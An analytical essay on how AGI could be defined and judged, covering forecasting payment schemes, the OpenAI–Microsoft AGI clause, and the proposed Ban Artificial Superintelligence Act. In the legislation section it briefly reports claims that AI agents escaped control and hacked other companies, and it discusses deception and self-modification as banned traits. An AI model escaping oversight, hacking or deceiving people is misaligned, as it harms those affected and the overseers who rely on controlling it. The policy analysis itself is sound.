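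Reciprocal scoring turns that kind of comparison into a payment. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed it in 2021. Two groups work separately on the same question, and each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median. If a forecaster answers *f* and the other group's median is *m*, the payment in dollars might be

1 − (*f* − *m*)².

A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and well informed should expect its forecast to be close to the true probability, so the best strategy is to estimate that probability. In one experiment, forecasters paid this way did about as well on ordinary, checkable questions as forecasters paid according to outcomes.

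Reciprocal scoring fails when someone knows something the others don't. Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks an event has a 60% chance, and expects the outsiders in the other group to say 20%. The engineer would expect to earn 1 − 0.4² = $0.84 for answering honestly and the full dollar for answering 20%. If the payment depended on the outcome, the engineer would expect $0.76 from answering 60% and only $0.60 from answering 20%. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards the best-informed person for withholding what they know, which is a serious weakness for AI questions because so much of the evidence is inside companies. It also rewards shared mistakes, since two AI forecasters trained on much the same text may agree on 7% or 8.8% whether or not either is right.

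A self-resolving market lets later traders mark the work of earlier ones. In the design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen described in 2023, traders state a probability one after another, and after each one a random draw decides whether the market closes. The last probability, *r*, then stands in for the outcome. A trader who moved the price from *q* to *q*′ earns an amount proportional to

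*r* × ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln[(1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*)].

With a scale of $100, someone who raises the price from 20% to 40% gains about $20 if the market closes at 50% and loses about $9 if it closes at 20%. The last few traders get a flat fee because no one trades after them to judge their answers. Since no one knows when the market will close, most traders have a reason to add what they know and to expect later traders to know more.

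The engineer does better here than under reciprocal scoring if later traders can learn from the engineer's trade. If they assume it was noise and push the price back, the engineer loses money by trading honestly. Traders can also settle on a price that reflects only what they expect of one another. The people on a flat fee earn the same whether or not they are right, so a friend with a large earlier position could easily tempt them to favor it.

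Polymarket's way of resolving disputes shows how this can go wrong when real money is involved. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the answer, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners, so each voter tries to vote with the majority. Usually that leads them to the true answer, because they expect other voters to choose it. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from March 2025 in which the vote went wrong. Traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to an American mineral deal asked for a ruling when few voters and no Polymarket staff were paying attention. An employee arrived with two minutes left and said the answer was no, then saw which way the vote was going and switched to yes. The final vote was 99% yes, although no deal had been made.

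One partial remedy for forecasts about AI is to hold back some of the money until the real outcome is known. If a share *w* of the payment depends on the outcome and the rest on the other group's median, using squared errors for both, a forecaster's best answer is

(1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × (the forecaster's own probability).

Holding back a quarter of the money would move the engineer's answer from 20% to 30%. Moving it to 50% would require holding back three-quarters, and the engineer would then wait until 2040 for most of the money.

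## Who declares the event, and who gains by it

The voters who settle Polymarket's disputes can hold bets on the answer. For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose rights once AGI arrived. For most of that time, OpenAI's board could decide whether AGI had arrived, though it had a much larger interest in the answer than Polymarket's voters have in theirs.

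### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. OpenAI later stated on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (Fortune, 2024), and Microsoft's licence did not cover any system that the board classed as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from the 2019 announcement until the clause ended.

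Microsoft would therefore keep the earlier models but lose access to AGI, the most valuable thing OpenAI could build. OpenAI got money and computing power without promising anyone the final product. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. The concession became harder as Microsoft built products on OpenAI's models. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe the OpenAI board's power to cut off access as the only risk in a licence that otherwise ran to 2030.

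An outsider could check almost none of this. OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in public since 2018, but the contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the charter's definition, and neither document lists the jobs that count. The contract was released about a week before closing arguments, according to the trial blog by Lopatto and Field (2026), and by then the clause no longer existed.

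The board, which could one day cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, was also less detached from Microsoft than the wording suggests. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, who returned within days under a new board. While negotiating his return, Altman talked to Microsoft executives about making the economist Larry Summers a director and asked whether they could "live with it", according to court documents that GeekWire describes.

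Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and by then owned a competitor, accused the board of the opposite bias. He argued that OpenAI already had AGI. In his complaint, which HackerNoon reprints, he pointed out that the board had made no such finding and that its silence kept Microsoft's licence in force. He also said that Q*, a reported internal project, might be "an even clearer and more striking example" of AGI. No court decided whether OpenAI had AGI. Musk lost because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

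### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a second test. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Many retellings changed two words. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (2024) describes AGI as arriving "once" a system can generate that much. If the profits are sufficient, a company that could make $100 billion from advertising has AGI. If they are only necessary, they restrain a board that might want to declare AGI early. The Information's wording supports the second reading. That reading also makes better commercial sense, because it protects the investors' returns before they lose anything. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92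 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for that return on about $13 billion of investment. Any link between that target and the choice of test is a guess.

Actual profits are easy to look up, but this test depended on what OpenAI's systems were *able* to earn. GeekWire puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. If the company kept 10% of that as profit every year, it would need 50 years to make $100 billion. If revenue grew tenfold again and the margin rose to 25%, it would need two years. Both margins are invented, and anyone judging "ability" would have had to pick a forecast somewhere between these two scenarios. Outsiders had no part in that judgment, since for more than a year they didn't know the test existed.

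Public accounts also leave unclear how the test fitted with the board's power. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI could decide alone until October 2025 and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Many people saw the clause as leverage OpenAI could use to end or change Microsoft's rights.

### A panel without names

By 2025 Microsoft had leverage of its own. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft could veto the change under their 2019 agreement. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval within months. The AGI clause was one of the terms under negotiation.

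On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments, although the companies would spread what was already due over a longer period. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at verification or after 2030, whichever came first. But it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, and it could now pursue AGI on its own.

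Reuters estimated that OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which at the 2025 level comes to at least $4 billion a year. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so the two companies' interests were only partly opposed. For each dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would own roughly 27 cents of what OpenAI kept and be about 73 cents worse off. With several billion dollars at stake, both companies still had good reason to fight over the payments.

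Outsiders now knew little more than that a panel would judge whether AGI had arrived. The Decoder pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* raised the same doubts about its members and criteria. The Decoder also called AGI a label that the companies could now apply or withdraw at their convenience. That seems too harsh, since a truly independent panel would have made it harder for either company to do so.

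A less obvious weakness was that, under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process. The panel could reject a false declaration, but it had no stated power to act if the event occurred and OpenAI didn't declare it. Microsoft had no reason to want such an omission corrected.

Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. A formal declaration should have gone to the panel, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publicly treated his remark as one. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", but readers had never seen the definition or the processes.

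The statement came on the day OpenAI announced an investment from Amazon. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report that $35 billion of it might depend on either a stock market listing or an AGI milestone. The companies were still negotiating the terms. The milestone was blacked out in the filing that followed, and GeekWire treats the link to AGI as speculation. If the report was right, a finding of AGI could have brought OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon and freed it from paying a fifth of its revenue to Microsoft. Outsiders could not tell whether both contracts would have defined AGI the same way.

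### Why both sides settled for dates

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the trigger. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20% and notes that the companies didn't specify the cap. Outsiders still can't see the cap, but they can verify when the payment period has ended.

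Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for payments from OpenAI that no panel could end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI lost the chance to end its payments early but could now sell through any cloud company. It had already made a deal with Amazon. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but took no legal action.

The announcement gives "certainty" and "predictability" as reasons for the switch, and an example with invented numbers shows what they might be worth. Suppose OpenAI owes $4 billion a year from the start of 2026, and both sides think the panel is equally likely to verify AGI at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2033. OpenAI would then pay either $8 billion or $32 billion, an average of $20 billion. Fixed payments through 2030 would also total $20 billion. On average, neither company would lose money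 by the switch, and the panel's vote would no longer create a $24 billion difference in what OpenAI pays.

The switch is harder if the two companies disagree about the odds. If OpenAI gives the early date an 80% chance, it expects to pay $12.8 billion. If Microsoft gives it a 20% chance, it expects to receive $27.2 billion, so no fixed sum suits them both. Their agreement on dates is therefore evidence that OpenAI did not confidently expect a panel to rule in its favour soon. The evidence is weak because the deal changed so much else, and because a company preparing to sell shares to the public may pay a lot to remove a clause that its future shareholders would struggle to value.

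Other industries have learned to tie payments to facts that somebody else records for other reasons. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and bondholders over what a catastrophe bond, which pays out after a disaster, covered in a 2008 hurricane. Such bonds now tend to use triggers like the wind speed at a named location. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, the later payments often depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. A wind-speed trigger avoids arguments about what the bond covers, but it is an imperfect proxy, because the gauge can miss a storm that destroys the next town. AGI has no equivalent of the gauge, which leaves a calendar date as the trigger.

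Altman has drawn a similar conclusion. He told CNBC that because AGI was a "near-term thing", OpenAI was no longer making deals that end when it arrives. The clause had already ended when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, so Microsoft didn't have to work out whether he had just declared AGI. That may have made the phrase easier to say, though there is no evidence Brockman was thinking of it.

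### When a declaration pays

The incentives behind the clause fit in one line of algebra. Suppose a party gains *V* if a judge accepts its declaration, loses *c* if the judge refuses it, and puts the chance of acceptance at *p*. Declaring pays on average when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(*V* + *c*).

If, to use invented figures, *V* is $10 billion and *c* is $1 billion, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold doesn't depend on the probability that AGI exists, so a developer that thinks it almost certainly hasn't built AGI should still declare if it sees a 10% chance of persuading the judge.

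The other party loses *V* if the judge accepts the declaration. If fighting it costs *k* and lowers the chance of acceptance by *d*, the party should fight whenever *d* × *V* exceeds *k*, even if it privately believes that AGI has arrived. With legal costs of $100 million, lowering the chance by one percentage point is enough. The party also has a reason to argue publicly for a high bar long before any declaration. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the test instead. The model would predict this, but Nadella may simply believe it, and plenty of economists with no stake would agree with him.

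When the developer is the judge, *p* is close to 1 and any positive *V* is enough. Yet OpenAI's board never declared AGI in the six years it could have. The profit test may have prevented it after 2023. For the earlier years, a likelier reason is that *V* was negative, because a declaration would have antagonised the company that supplied OpenAI's money and computers. The threat of a declaration could still have been useful in negotiations, even if making one would have been a disaster.

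A neutral panel makes *p* depend on the facts. Suppose it accepts 90% of true declarations and 5% of false ones, and the developer thinks there is a probability *q* that its system meets the definition. Then

*p* = 0.9 × *q* + 0.05 × (1 − *q*).

With the same stakes as before, *p* passes 9% when *q* is only about 5%, so the developer declares even when its claim is very likely false, although the panel is good. Out of 100 declarations made when *q* is 10%, 10 are true and 90 are false. The panel accepts 9 of the true ones and 4 or 5 of the false ones, so a third of the declarations it accepts are false.

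Raising the penalty for a failed declaration helps more than adding experts. The developer will wait until it thinks the declaration is as likely true as false only if the threshold equals *p* at that point, which requires a *c* of about $9 billion, and few companies would agree to that. A ban on new declarations for several years after a refusal costs nothing up front and also stops repeated attempts. Without a ban, a developer that makes five false declarations to panels with independent 5% error rates has a 23% chance of getting at least one accepted.

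The two sides will also fight over who sits on the panel. If one member's known views shift the chance of acceptance by five percentage points, that seat is worth $500 million to each side. The contract should therefore settle in advance who appoints the members and who pays them.

All of this assumes that the developer wants the event to have happened. If a declaration brings new duties or lost revenue, *V* is negative and the developer says nothing. A panel that acts only on the developer's declaration would then never meet, so either somebody else has to be able to convene it or it has to review every new leading model on a schedule.

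### Six possible judges

The table compares the candidates in general terms. Real contracts and laws can change most of the entries.

| Judge | Independence | Access to evidence | Speed | Liability for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Complete | Days | Partners and investors may sue |
| Counterparty | None, usually with the opposite bias | Whatever the contract allows | Days | The developer may sue |
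| Expert panel | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Whatever the parties hand over | Weeks to months | Mostly reputation |
| Evaluator with inside access | Good, but needs the developer's goodwill | Deep, though partly unpublishable | Weeks | Reputation and future access |
| Government agency | Independent of both parties, exposed to politics | Strong if the law lets it demand records | Months, longer with appeals | Courts can reverse it |
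| Market oracle | Poor if voters hold bets | Public information only | Days | Voters lose money for leaving the majority |

The judges who know the most also have the most at stake. A developer can see all its unreleased models, but a market oracle (the group of voters or the program that settles bets) may not know they exist. Evaluators with inside access come closest to combining knowledge with independence, but the developer may not let them publish their best evidence, as METR found at Anthropic. The developer may also not invite back an evaluator that annoys it.

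Rival developers are a seventh candidate. They have the expertise to test a frontier model and no wish to flatter it, and they would also learn a great deal about a competitor. But a rival would be a poor judge of a trigger that affected its own market. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that a plan of this kind got as far as contracts between the two companies and then collapsed.

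It is hard to decide how liable any outside judge should be for mistakes. A judge who faces no penalty has less reason to be careful. But an academic who earns a modest fee for sitting on a panel will not serve if the losing side can sue for $10 billion, so the parties would probably have to protect panel members from lawsuits. Requiring the panel to publish its reasons is an easy substitute for liability, because other experts can then point out its errors.

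Splitting the job among several parties avoids some of these problems. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that companies test their own models, that qualified third parties also assess them, and that governments test the most advanced ones before release, with more outside scrutiny as the risk rises. The proposal covers safety testing and doesn't address who should declare AGI, but the same division would suit a trigger. The developer supplies the evidence, an evaluator with inside access checks it, and a panel or agency with no stake applies the rule. This is slower and costs more than using a single judge, though the cost is very small compared with the sums in OpenAI's contracts.

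### Who gains from vague words

People with a stake in AGI have publicly favoured definitions that suit them, though this doesn't show that anyone was insincere. Musk argued for a low bar when reaching it would have ended a competitor's deal. Nadella argued for a high bar when reaching it would have hurt Microsoft. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" when, as The Decoder observed, OpenAI's largest partnership depended on it.

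Altman has since said, in a livestream quoted in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, that he would rather aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder takes this to mean that OpenAI will write the definition once it reaches the goal. A kinder reading is that the company will define the goal now and then work towards it. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the date should ask before 2028 which he meant.

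The rest of this paragraph is inference from what each party stands to gain. A developer raising money can use a vague definition of AGI to tell investors that it is close, while telling a partner who would lose by its arrival that it hasn't happened yet. But once a payment to the developer depends on the definition, the developer wants it to be exact, so that the payer can't refuse. GeekWire reports that Amazon could have to invest its remaining $35 billion on five business days' notice. That obligation would be very hard to enforce if the milestone were only "AGI", which is a reason to suspect that the blacked-out text contains something more precise.

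Rivals want a low bar for declaring AGI when the declaration would take something away from the leader, and a high one when it would bring the leader customers and prestige. They also have reason to favor technical limits such as a cap on pretraining loss, which helps whoever is behind.

Sceptics benefit from vagueness as much as enthusiasts do. Someone who says that AI isn't "really" intelligent can give a new reason each time AI passes a test, and never has to concede. Marcus gave up that protection when he bet money on ten tasks. A forecaster who predicts AGI without defining it is just as hard to prove wrong, but can't earn credit for being right. Good forecasters therefore have reason to prefer exact terms, which bad forecasters should avoid because their errors would show.

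Whether regulators prefer broad wording or an exact threshold depends on what they fear. Broad wording lets an agency cover a system that nobody foresaw, but it also gives critics grounds to call the agency's decisions arbitrary. With an exact threshold, a company knows whether its system is covered, but it can also stop just below the threshold. Who has to prove that a system meets the definition may matter as much as the wording, and legislators would have to settle that in the bill.

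The public usually gains from exact wording, provided that it can read it, but a vague public definition might serve outside observers better than a precise secret one. The profit test was fairly exact by the standards of this subject, but it didn't help outsiders because it was secret. The charter's phrase is vague, but it was public, so journalists could quote it to OpenAI and ask what had changed.

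### The case for leaving it vague

OpenAI and Microsoft could hardly have written a good definition in 2019. If they had tried, they might well have chosen something like Anthony's four tests for Metaculus, and a false alarm could then have ended Microsoft's access within a few years. A loose phrase let them sign a deal quickly and postpone the argument until they knew what the technology was like. They never had to litigate the phrase, but they renegotiated it twice in public, and the surviving version is much clearer than anything they could have agreed on at the start.

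Vague standards are also harder to game. A company can train a model to score 90% on a named test, but it can't train one to meet a standard like "most economically valuable work" without knowing how a judge will interpret that phrase. Courts regularly apply phrases such as "reasonable care", and firms unsure where the limit lies may stay further from it.

These are good reasons for two companies that expect to keep dealing with each other. Even for them, whoever had more leverage when the postponed argument came up won it. In 2025 that leverage depended on SoftBank's deadline and Microsoft's veto, which had nothing to do with how capable OpenAI's models were. Courts can apply "reasonable care" because they have centuries of cases to draw on, but they have no decided cases about AGI. Strangers who bet against each other can't renegotiate, and neither can people who live under a law.

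Parties who can't agree on a test can still add a cutoff date. The October 2025 agreement set 2030 as the cutoff for research methods, so the contract would still have settled the matter if the panel had never met or its members had never agreed.

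## Writing a definition into law

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop a definition that no longer suited them because nobody else was party to it. A company can't drop a legal definition it dislikes, so it pays lawyers to look for loopholes. A law also has to apply earlier than most definitions do. A forecast question on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035 can be answered in 2036, but a law meant to prevent the catastrophe has to cover the AI before it does any harm.

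People also need to know in advance what a law forbids. A developer who misreads a criminal statute may go to prison, a far more serious consequence than the points a forecaster loses by misreading a question. American courts therefore refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague to follow. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that carried a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to decide which crimes qualified.

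Courts have one advantage over forecasters and bettors, because they can order a company to hand over its records. For example, METR had to leave much of its best evidence on Anthropic's research speed out of its public report, but a prosecutor could subpoena that evidence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, along with any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department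 of AI*.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Most people would call a machine that only matches humans AGI, so this wording would have banned AGI too. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

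Dropping "match" made the definition stricter but left open which humans the system has to beat. On Google DeepMind's scale, matching the median skilled adult and outperforming everyone are three levels apart. The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. Suppose an expert witness draws up 100 tasks in ten domains, and 60 of the tasks are in coding and mathematics. An AI that beats people at only those 60 exceeds them in most tasks but in only two of the ten domains. The prosecution would count tasks, the defence would count domains, and each side would bring its own list. To prove that a system meets this clause, a prosecutor would need test results, a human comparison group and a list of tasks that the defence couldn't easily replace with another.

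The September summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Making the modification would be the most convincing proof, but the prosecution would then have built a system that the bill bans. A court would probably have to rely on the company's records of similar changes to earlier models.

The other half of the definition covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test this directly. A prosecutor could test parts of it, such as breaking into a simulated power grid or earning money and hiding it, and then argue that a system that can do each part can do the whole. But if a plan needs five independent steps and the AI has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, the whole plan works only 33% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one works is 98%. Whether the AI's capabilities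 are "sufficient" therefore depends on how many failed attempts people would tolerate before stopping it, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about that.

### The precursor traits

The traits matter more than the definition of superintelligence, because a single trait would make a system illegal. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘Superintelligence’ Ban Would Criminalize Today’s AI for What Tomorrow’s AI Might Do* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's general test, which is whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with such a trait, even inside a company. Covering internal use is sensible, since an intelligence explosion would probably start inside a company.

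The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The evidence would be company records of how fast research went before and after staff started using the AI. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.3 times, which a jury might not call "greatly". Reason points out that the prosecution could avoid arguing over that word by proving that the system automates research, since "greatly" modifies only "accelerate".

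Other traits include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Deception is easy to prove but far too common to be a useful criterion. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, and a spam filter that retrains itself modifies its own functions. A judge would presumably read both traits together with "could lead to" and exclude such programs, but that phrase is at least as vague as the one the Supreme Court struck down in 2015.

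Representative Brad Sherman drafted a narrower version of the deception trait in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists "verifiable deception to achieve uncontrollable goals" among its warning signs. This wording would exclude the poker program, but the prosecution would then have to prove what the AI's goals were.

Uplift is the easiest trait to measure, because testers can compare people who have the AI with people who don't. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices complete a step in making a weapon with the AI's help, and 10 out of 100 do so with only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. That might be strong enough evidence for a scientist to publish, but a defence lawyer would argue that it leaves reasonable doubt. A larger trial would help, but it would also teach more people to make weapons.

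### Whether it outlaws today's AI

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the traits the bill lists. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

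The sponsors had reasons for writing a broad definition. If today's systems are already out of control, the definition should cover them. An earlier press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach by its agents. The release also notes that all three companies had promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and argues that none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

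Reason therefore seems right about what the bill covers, but the sponsors could reply that they intended this. They would have more trouble explaining how the temporary pause on advanced AI fits with the permanent ban on precursor traits. If every leading model can already speed up AI research, the permanent ban covers all of them, and the new department would have very few advanced systems left to approve. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but companies may find it very hard to remove a model's ability to do AI research and keep its ability to write ordinary software.

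Extending the penalties to recklessness is easier to defend. If the rule punished only intentional violations, a company could protect itself by never testing for the traits. A developer is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it, so prosecutors could use warnings from the company's own staff as evidence. Companies would still have a reason to keep such warnings out of writing.

Broad wording does less harm when the consequences of meeting the definition are milder. An earlier bill from 2025 also referred to systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a government programme would assess such systems. If a system were wrongly judged to meet the definition, its developer would spend some weeks on testing, whereas the same mistake under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act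 could send someone to prison for 20 years.

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The present bill uses the term once without defining it, so the shorter bill would need to define it.

### Why an outcome makes a poor definition

Some proposals to ban AGI define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues that such a rule can't work as law, because nobody could be sure that a system was forbidden until it had caused extinction, and by then there would be no one left to prosecute.

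Hernandez would ban the precursors instead and make companies strictly liable for them, regardless of intent or how careful they were. Other laws already do something like this. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data, and American export law punishes the unlicensed supply of restricted software. Hernandez cites the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid. It prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those that manipulate people, but lets them build the systems, and the usual penalty is a fine. Large companies might treat it like tax law, complying with the exact wording while still doing perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to stop.

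The bill's disempowerment clause only partly avoids this objection. It refers to a capability, so in principle it applies before the harm, but the only conclusive evidence of the capability would still be the harm itself. The precursor traits are much closer to what Hernandez recommends, but Hernandez wants precise thresholds, and none of the traits the sponsors have publicised contains a number.

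Hernandez was partly answering the writer TsviBT, who had asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem, given that the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. To convict someone of murder, a jury has to decide what the killer intended, and sometimes whether the killer reasonably believed that the victim was about to attack, though nobody can observe either directly. TsviBT also thinks that a ban could work even if it had loopholes, because most researchers want to publish their work and want society to approve of it.

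Hernandez replies that a society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a wrong verdict about AGI. Hernandez also expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, which deter companies less than prison does. The bill's 20-year prison sentences address the concern about fines, but not the danger of a wrong verdict.

It is hard to say which side is right, because vague wording deters some people more than others. A university researcher who can't tell whether a project is legal will probably drop it. A company with a hundred lawyers will get a legal opinion describing how to go ahead. TsviBT's argument is therefore strongest for university researchers, whom a ban has less need to deter because they are less likely than such a company to build a superintelligence.

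### Plutonium and software

Hernandez uses arms control as the model for a precise law. Nuclear treaties rely on figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg a distance of 300 km, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity".

These figures are less like bans than Hernandez suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The 25 kg refers to the uranium-235 in enriched uranium. The agency plans its inspections so that it would notice if either amount went missing. Countries may own far more, and Japan legally stores several tonnes of plutonium at home. The missile figures come from an agreement among exporting countries about what to sell.

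The comparison is still useful, but it supports a different rule from the one Hernandez wants. Inspectors can use a number to decide where to look even if the law doesn't use it to define what is illegal.

Even this modest version works less well for software. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, an inspector can weigh the store and find it 8 kg short, but a thief who copies an AI leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1980, because physics sets the amount, but no physical law fixes how much training a dangerous AI needs.

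The United States once set a precise legal limit for software. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption and generally let companies sell products abroad only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Anyone could check a key's length. But supporters of the programmer Phil Zimmermann published the code of his much stronger program as a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned it back in. By 1997 a graduate student with a network of ordinary workstations could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, so the limit no longer marked a useful distinction.

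The closest AI equivalent of an enrichment plant is a data centre full of specialised chips, which is large, expensive and hard to hide. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), a bill from March, targets these buildings. An inspector can see whether one is being built, but not whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or running a film recommendation system. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends developing verification tools and building a fully verifiable data centre. Most of the tools for AI still have to be built, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to develop theirs.

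### Counting operations

Legislators who want a numerical threshold usually base it on computing power, measured by the arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, and the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10²⁵ operations, Stan reports.

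A developer can work out the number before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

because the model uses about two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to learn from the result. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European line. Two trillion more tokens would put it just above. The developer therefore gets clear notice, and also knows exactly where to stop.

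An outsider can roughly check the figure. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a month. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $14 million. Chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices leave records that an auditor can compare with what the company reported.

The number of training operations is only a proxy for a model's ability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Suppose legislators choose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2026 because tests show that models trained with that much computing can help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for any given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year.

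| Year | Operations needed to reach the feared ability | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁵ | $14 million |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.5 million |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $170,000 |

By 2030, anyone with $170,000 could train such a model using about 1% of the threshold. The law would still apply to every large model, but it would not cover the danger it was written for. Lowering the threshold each year would keep such models covered, but by 2030 the law would also apply to a great many universities and small firms. Legislators would then have to choose between inspecting thousands of harmless projects and leaving some dangerous ones uninspected.

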